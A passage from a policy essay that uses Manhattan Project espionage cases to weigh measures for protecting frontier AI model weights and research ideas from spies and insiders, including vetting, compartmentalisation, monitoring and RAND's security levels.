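A capable government would probably try several methods at once. AI Frontiers describes state intelligence organisations with more than 1,000 people, some of whom could hack a developer's network while others recruited its employees, tampered with its hardware or measured its machines' power use for clues about a model's design. An insider could still help by supplying a password or explaining how the network is laid out. The contractor in the Mythos case reportedly gave limited help of this kind.

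But AI developers have one advantage that Groves lacked. Nevo points out that most work at an AI company does not require read access to the full weights of its best model. Fuchs had to understand the theory of implosion to work on it, whereas an engineer can improve a model without being able to copy it. Developers can therefore restrict access to the weights much more tightly than Los Alamos could restrict its central secret, though they cannot do the same with the ideas that researchers carry in their heads.

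### Secrets that age quickly

The Nagasaki design was still worth copying four years after the Americans used it, but AI models go out of date much faster. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had Mythos 5 by June. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts told the government that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", the Associated Press reported. Someone who stole the April model's weights would have had a shorter lead over honest competitors than the Soviets had with the bomb.

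This makes a single theft less valuable but a lasting source more valuable, because somebody who could copy each new model would keep a rival close to the frontier. Saving time also matters more when progress is fast. The year or two that espionage probably saved the Soviet Union would cover several generations of AI models. An outdated model can still do whatever damage it could do when it was new, at least until people have repaired the flaws it exploits.

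### Motives without communism

Soviet intelligence had a supply of volunteers that no government is likely to have today. Fuchs and Hall both approached the Soviets themselves, and neither did it for money. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that communism had a following among educated people worldwide, and that a significant share of the best scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union. China's government has no comparable following among foreign engineers.

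Other motives remain, and the essay suggests nationalism, money and the belief among some programmers that software should be open to everyone. Hall's reasoning could also appeal to someone who is not a communist. He said at the time that the Soviet Union should not face blackmail from the only countries with the bomb, and an AI researcher might likewise decide that no company or country should have a powerful model to itself. That researcher might publish the weights, which would give foreign governments the model without any contact with their spies.

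The essay warns that a state might also use threats to force its citizens abroad to help. Percy Sillitoe had this fear about Boris Davison, whose parents were in Russia. But treating everyone from a rival country as a possible spy is also dangerous. During the Cold War the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

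## What does this history suggest for AI developers and their partners?

The wartime cases support six measures that an AI developer could take, but each would have missed at least one known atomic spy, and each uses up time, money or goodwill. The cases also include only spies who were eventually discovered, so they may be a poor guide to more careful ones.

### Ask how a partner reached its answer

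Before admitting an outside evaluator or a contractor's staff, a developer can ask what checks the partner made on each person and whether anybody objected. Fuchs's case is the best reason to ask, because the British vouched for him without disclosing MI5's doubts. Asking a partner would not have stopped David Greenglass, because the US Army itself sent him to Los Alamos.

An AI developer would also have to ask about its partners' suppliers, since the reported route to Claude Mythos Preview began with a flaw in software that the contractor Mercor used. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends that suppliers' security match the developer's. A developer can require that in a contract with a small supplier, but it has much less power over a cloud company whose machines it depends on.

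Partners will expect to ask the same questions in return, and some of them are competitors that would like to know more about a rival's staff. The common procedures the atomic partners discussed in 1951 avoided this problem, but Groves would not have learned from them that some MI5 officers were worried about Fuchs. A better compromise might be to disclose that an objection exists but keep the evidence private.

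### Check people again when their work changes

Nobody checked Fuchs again when he moved to Los Alamos, although the move gave him access to nearly everything about the bomb. A second check could have started with his communist brother-in-law in Massachusetts.

Engelbert Broda stayed in the same job, but his work became more sensitive as the bomb and the reactor became more closely connected. The same can happen at an AI company. An engineer who joined to work on a model that wrote mediocre code may have access two years later to one that finds flaws in classified systems. Developers therefore need to review access when a model becomes more dangerous, as well as when an employee is promoted.

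Theodore Hall would probably have passed a second check in the summer of 1944, because he did not approach the Soviets until October.

The main drawback is delay. A standard US government background check can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers, whereas Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in about two months. If researchers had to wait for a full investigation at every change, the model they were waiting to work on would often be out of date before they could start. A short interview about outside jobs and business interests would be much quicker. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who was discussing a job with a Chinese start-up, could have lied in such an interview, but Google would at least have had a false statement to check.

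### Put the effort where the access is

The wartime security force had to worry about the whole workforce, although only a few hundred people knew enough to help the Soviet Union much. An AI developer can start by listing everyone who could copy its best model's weights, then everyone who knows enough about its research to save a rival a lot of time.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how short the first list should be. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A shorter list is much faster to vet. If one investigator needs a week for each thorough check, vetting 30 people would take about seven months and vetting 3,000 would take nearly 58 years.

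Seniority is a poor guide to who belongs on the list. The MED gave bodyguards to Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Compton and Fermi, while Fuchs and Hall attracted much less attention. Any check confined to scientists would have missed Melita Norwood, a secretary who copied the papers that passed through her office. Her closest equivalents at an AI company are the people who run its email, messaging and personnel systems. The Cathedral test showed how much an intruder could learn from such systems without accessing the model weights.

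Concentrating the checks on a few employees spares the rest, but those few must put up with more intrusion, and rivals would be especially eager to hire them.

### Give each partner its own limits

Compartmentalisation restricted Fuchs to one process in New York but not at Los Alamos, where the British Mission could see every report. Groves also limited Alan Nunn May's visits to Chicago, but too late to make much difference.

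An outside tester who needs to query a model does not need its weights, the details of its training or the names of unreleased models. If a developer limits each partner to the access its work requires, a spy or an intruder at one partner gets only what that partner had.

This measure would miss a spy like George Koval. He was an American soldier, so no limit on the British or Canadians applied to him, and his job monitoring radiation took him almost anywhere at Oak Ridge.

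AI developers also face a problem that Groves did not. In another RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that an AI coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may show employees material from projects they are not allowed to see.

Limiting what partners can see also makes them less useful. An evaluator who sees very little of a model may miss its dangers. The evaluator might also publish something sensitive by mistake, as Gordon Dean of the Atomic Energy Commission feared Britain and Canada would.

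### Assume that screening will fail

No interview could have caught Hall before he decided to spy. Soviet cables exposed him and a Soviet defector exposed May, but only after both men had passed on secrets. An AI developer would want to detect a theft while it was happening.

Theft of model weights is easier to catch than theft of bomb designs was, because the thief has to move a huge file. RAND recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system, and decoy files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. After the contractor Edward Snowden leaked National Security Agency (NSA) documents in 2013, the agency began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks, according to AI Frontiers. Ding uploaded files to a personal account for about a year, so good monitoring could have stopped him much earlier.

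Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list *canary traps*, in which each suspect receives a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. Canary traps at Los Alamos might have exposed a spy. The conflicting details would also have made Soviet scientists doubt the bomb design, which they trusted partly because Fuchs's and Hall's reports agreed. But the laboratory's own scientists would have been working from the false details too.

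Fuchs could have evaded most of these methods. He was entitled to read the reports and could write down what he remembered, so a log of who had opened which document would have looked normal. An AI researcher can likewise tell a rival from memory which experiments failed.

Monitoring also affects honest employees. It produces false alarms, and people who feel watched may leave.

### Pass warnings on

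Several warnings about atomic spies never reached the people who could have used them. MI5 had been watching Fuchs, but the British apparently did not tell the Americans this before his 1947 visit. Nobody seems to have connected Greenglass with his brother-in-law, whom the Army had fired as a communist. Sharing warnings would not have stopped Oscar Seborer, because no agency seems to have had one about him until after the war.

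Technical warnings are the easiest for AI companies to share. A developer that learns of a break-in at a supplier can warn the supplier's other customers. Mercor's breach, for example, affected both Anthropic and Meta. US Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June 2026, provides for a clearinghouse for information about vulnerabilities, according to *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026). The clearinghouse should help companies repair software, but it does not cover engineers who leave one developer under suspicion and apply to another.

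Warnings about people are riskier to share. A list of suspects could easily become a blacklist, and investigators make mistakes, as the FBI did when it mistook Joseph Weichbrod for Julius Rosenberg. Anyone named on the list would need a way to find out and reply.

A warning can also reach a spy, as the papers on May's case reached Donald Maclean and Kim Philby. Warnings therefore have to go to few people, which makes it more likely that someone who needs one will not get it.

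### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study is the usual reference for deciding how well a developer should protect its weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
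|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Good passwords and encrypted disks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | An insider-threat programme, guarded data centres |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, occasional integrity tests of staff, vetting of investors |
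| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside world, supervised access for everyone |

Protection against insiders begins only at SL3. A company at SL2 may have good defences against hackers and still be vulnerable to its own employees, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. Stopping a spy like Fuchs, who worked for a government that badly wanted the secret, would require SL5.

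At SL5, a developer keeps its weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies that serve customers. Guards inspect devices, and nobody with access can take large amounts of data out of the room. The developer writes its own software and makes its own hardware, or buys them only from extremely reliable suppliers. If the system breaks, engineers are not allowed to connect a laptop to fix it, even if customers are waiting. An attacker must get through eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3.

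RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. One reason is that companies sell the use of their models over the internet, and nobody knew how to protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to close the gap. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the level into a formal standard, but meeting such a standard would take far more work than writing it. The experts also disagreed about whether SL5 was achievable. Some thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states, while others thought SL3 was enough against everybody.

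Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five matching levels for research ideas, and the upper ones look much like Los Alamos. The fourth requires employees to report their relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and take compulsory holidays so that a colleague might notice something odd while they are away. For the most sensitive ideas, the fifth also requires government clearances or an equivalent and bans remote work. It provides living quarters on site as well.

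The experts behind these levels considered human spying the most serious threat to ideas. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reached a similar view in 1951, concluding that checks on people mattered most and barriers and document controls were secondary. That is still true for protecting ideas, but less true for protecting model weights, which hardly anyone needs to read directly.

It is harder to judge how much the upper levels would slow research. Only one of the study's 20 workshop participants had expertise in AI research, so the group was better placed to assess the threat than the damage to scientific work. The authors do acknowledge that keeping people in separate compartments is particularly difficult in AI, where researchers often combine ideas from several fields.

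### What was in place in 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

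The companies agreed to four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company monitors what its models can do and makes sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement. The signatories added that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

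These promises are about how models behave. None of the four includes vetting employees, guarding weights against theft or checking suppliers, so a company could keep them all and still hire a spy.

The third layer may create a new risk, since an outside auditor needs access to do the job. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, so each company chooses its own. If several chose the same firm, one dishonest auditor could learn secrets from all of them. Companies could reduce this risk by vetting auditors as carefully as their own staff and showing them only what the audit requires.

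The June executive order comes closer to addressing the problem of insiders. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and their developers may give the government access before a wider release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) adds that this access is subject to protections, including some against insider risk. The Quebec Agreement contained no protections against insider risk. But the scheme is voluntary, and its value will depend on what the protections require of the officials who handle the models. The order also makes it government policy to protect American technology from foreign adversaries, as the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) notes.

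It is harder to say how well the companies screen their own people. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly publish everything about their defences, because attackers would read it too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already be taking the measures in RAND's lower security levels. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND's second level does not allow. Outsiders must therefore take much of a developer's security on trust, as the MED did with Britain's.

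### The case for government-grade security

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) argue that companies cannot fix this by themselves. Their report for Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI and national security, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. A former OpenAI researcher told them that executives expected at most a light penalty for bad security, whereas falling behind could mean losing the race. He admitted he was guessing, but the incentive is real because a company that loses its weights bears only part of the harm. It is therefore likely to spend less on protecting them than the country would want.

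Their other strong argument is that building secure data centres takes years, as would replacing Chinese-made components. A government that acted only after a disastrous theft would therefore wait years for protection. They want a national project to have a new data centre and security designed in from the start.

They also claim that China's government has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American developers. Readers cannot check this claim, because many of the sources are anonymous and parts of the report are blacked out. Their argument does not depend on it, because the incentives and building times would be the same even if nobody had stolen anything yet.

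Arnold (2025) makes a less drastic proposal in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. He would leave low-risk models alone and require federal vetting and clearances only for people who work on the most dangerous ones. Arnold has written extensively about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, so he does not favor it by default. His scheme fits the history better than a single project would, because it puts the strictest checks where a spy could do the most damage.

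The Manhattan Project complicates the case for a government takeover of AI development. The Army ran Los Alamos, and at least four people there still spied for the Soviet Union. A government could impose rules that no company would choose, but its mistakes would also affect every developer at once.

### Is it feasible, and would it end?

AI Frontiers doubts that wartime conditions could work again. Scientists at Los Alamos lived on a guarded site and could discuss their work only with close colleagues. Today's engineers can take other jobs, and Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told the publication that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would "go work at a startup".

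Nevo replied that SL5's strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly on the most sensitive parts of the best models, so a whole company would not have to work in a sealed building. This largely answers Ball's objection for model weights, but less well for research ideas, which many more people need to know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict more sharply with productivity there.

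In a 2021 passage quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the historian Alex Wellerstein warns other scientific fields that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast", and that controls may not stop a technology from spreading. The McMahon Act supports both points, since it still limited what Americans could tell the British years after the Soviet Union had tested the Nagasaki design.

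Wellerstein thinks some secrecy may be justified for information that others are unlikely to discover independently, that could do much more harm than good, and that somebody can control. Weights can meet the first condition because a rival will not hit on the same numbers by chance, though it may well train a model that is just as good. Many research ideas do not meet it, since several companies are working on the same problems and may find the same answers within months. His warning is therefore more persuasive against classifying AI research in general than against keeping weights secret.

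The essay adds that secrecy could make AI itself less safe. If outside researchers cannot examine a model, they may not notice that its goals differ from those its makers intended. A developer can reduce this risk by letting trusted outsiders study the model without giving them a copy, but must then decide which outsiders to trust.

### The researchers born abroad

The hardest objection to strict vetting is that it could drive out the people who make the work possible. The Manhattan Project relied on refugees such as Otto Frisch, Rudolf Peierls and Enrico Fermi, and nobody could fully check their pasts. Frontier AI also depends on foreign-born researchers, and nearly 50 per cent of the top ones come originally from China.

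AI Frontiers cited that figure in April 2025 from the think tank MacroPolo, which sorted roughly the top fifth of researchers by where they took their first degree. It is not a count of staff at American companies. It includes people who have since become American citizens and leaves out researchers from India, Europe and elsewhere, so the share born outside the United States must be higher. Harris and Harris say that Chinese nationals make up "a large fraction" of frontier researchers in American laboratories, but give no number.

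Even a good check would reject far more honest people than spies. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that fewer than one in a thousand Manhattan Project employees spied for the Soviet Union. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 researchers are spies, and that a check catches eight of them but wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the others. It would turn away about 200 innocent people along with the eight spies. That might be worthwhile if each of the eight could have taken a model's weights, but it hardly would be if most of them worked on a company's website.

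The people turned away would keep doing research. The essay points out that careful developers could lose talent to competitors that worry less about spies and safety. Some might go home and help the government that the vetting was meant to keep out, as Qian Xuesen did after the United States deported him.

One reply is to judge individuals regardless of where they were born, since a ban on foreigners would have kept out Frisch and Peierls but not Greenglass or Hall. That is a good reason to judge individuals, but American investigators cannot freely interview someone's old neighbours in China, just as they could not visit Kiel in 1943. AI Frontiers suggests that checks might be impossible to complete for a large fraction of the people a national project would want. If an unfinished check counts as a failure, vetting individuals would in practice exclude people by nationality.

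A better response is to limit the strictest checks to people who can copy the weights. A researcher whose check is incomplete could still do most kinds of work, so the company would keep the researcher and lose only some flexibility. It would have to keep jobs without that access from becoming a second-class career, or the best people would leave anyway.

Harris and Harris would answer that the danger is real, because China's government uses people with family or financial ties to the mainland as intelligence sources. They include American citizens among those at risk, which is a reason not to rely on nationality. Threats against relatives endanger the employee as well as the company, and the company needs the employee to report them.

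Boris Davison told British investigators that the Soviets had tried to recruit him, as a security officer would hope, but the government still eased him out of Harwell. If an AI developer treats its foreign-born staff this way, the next person who comes under pressure will learn not to report it.
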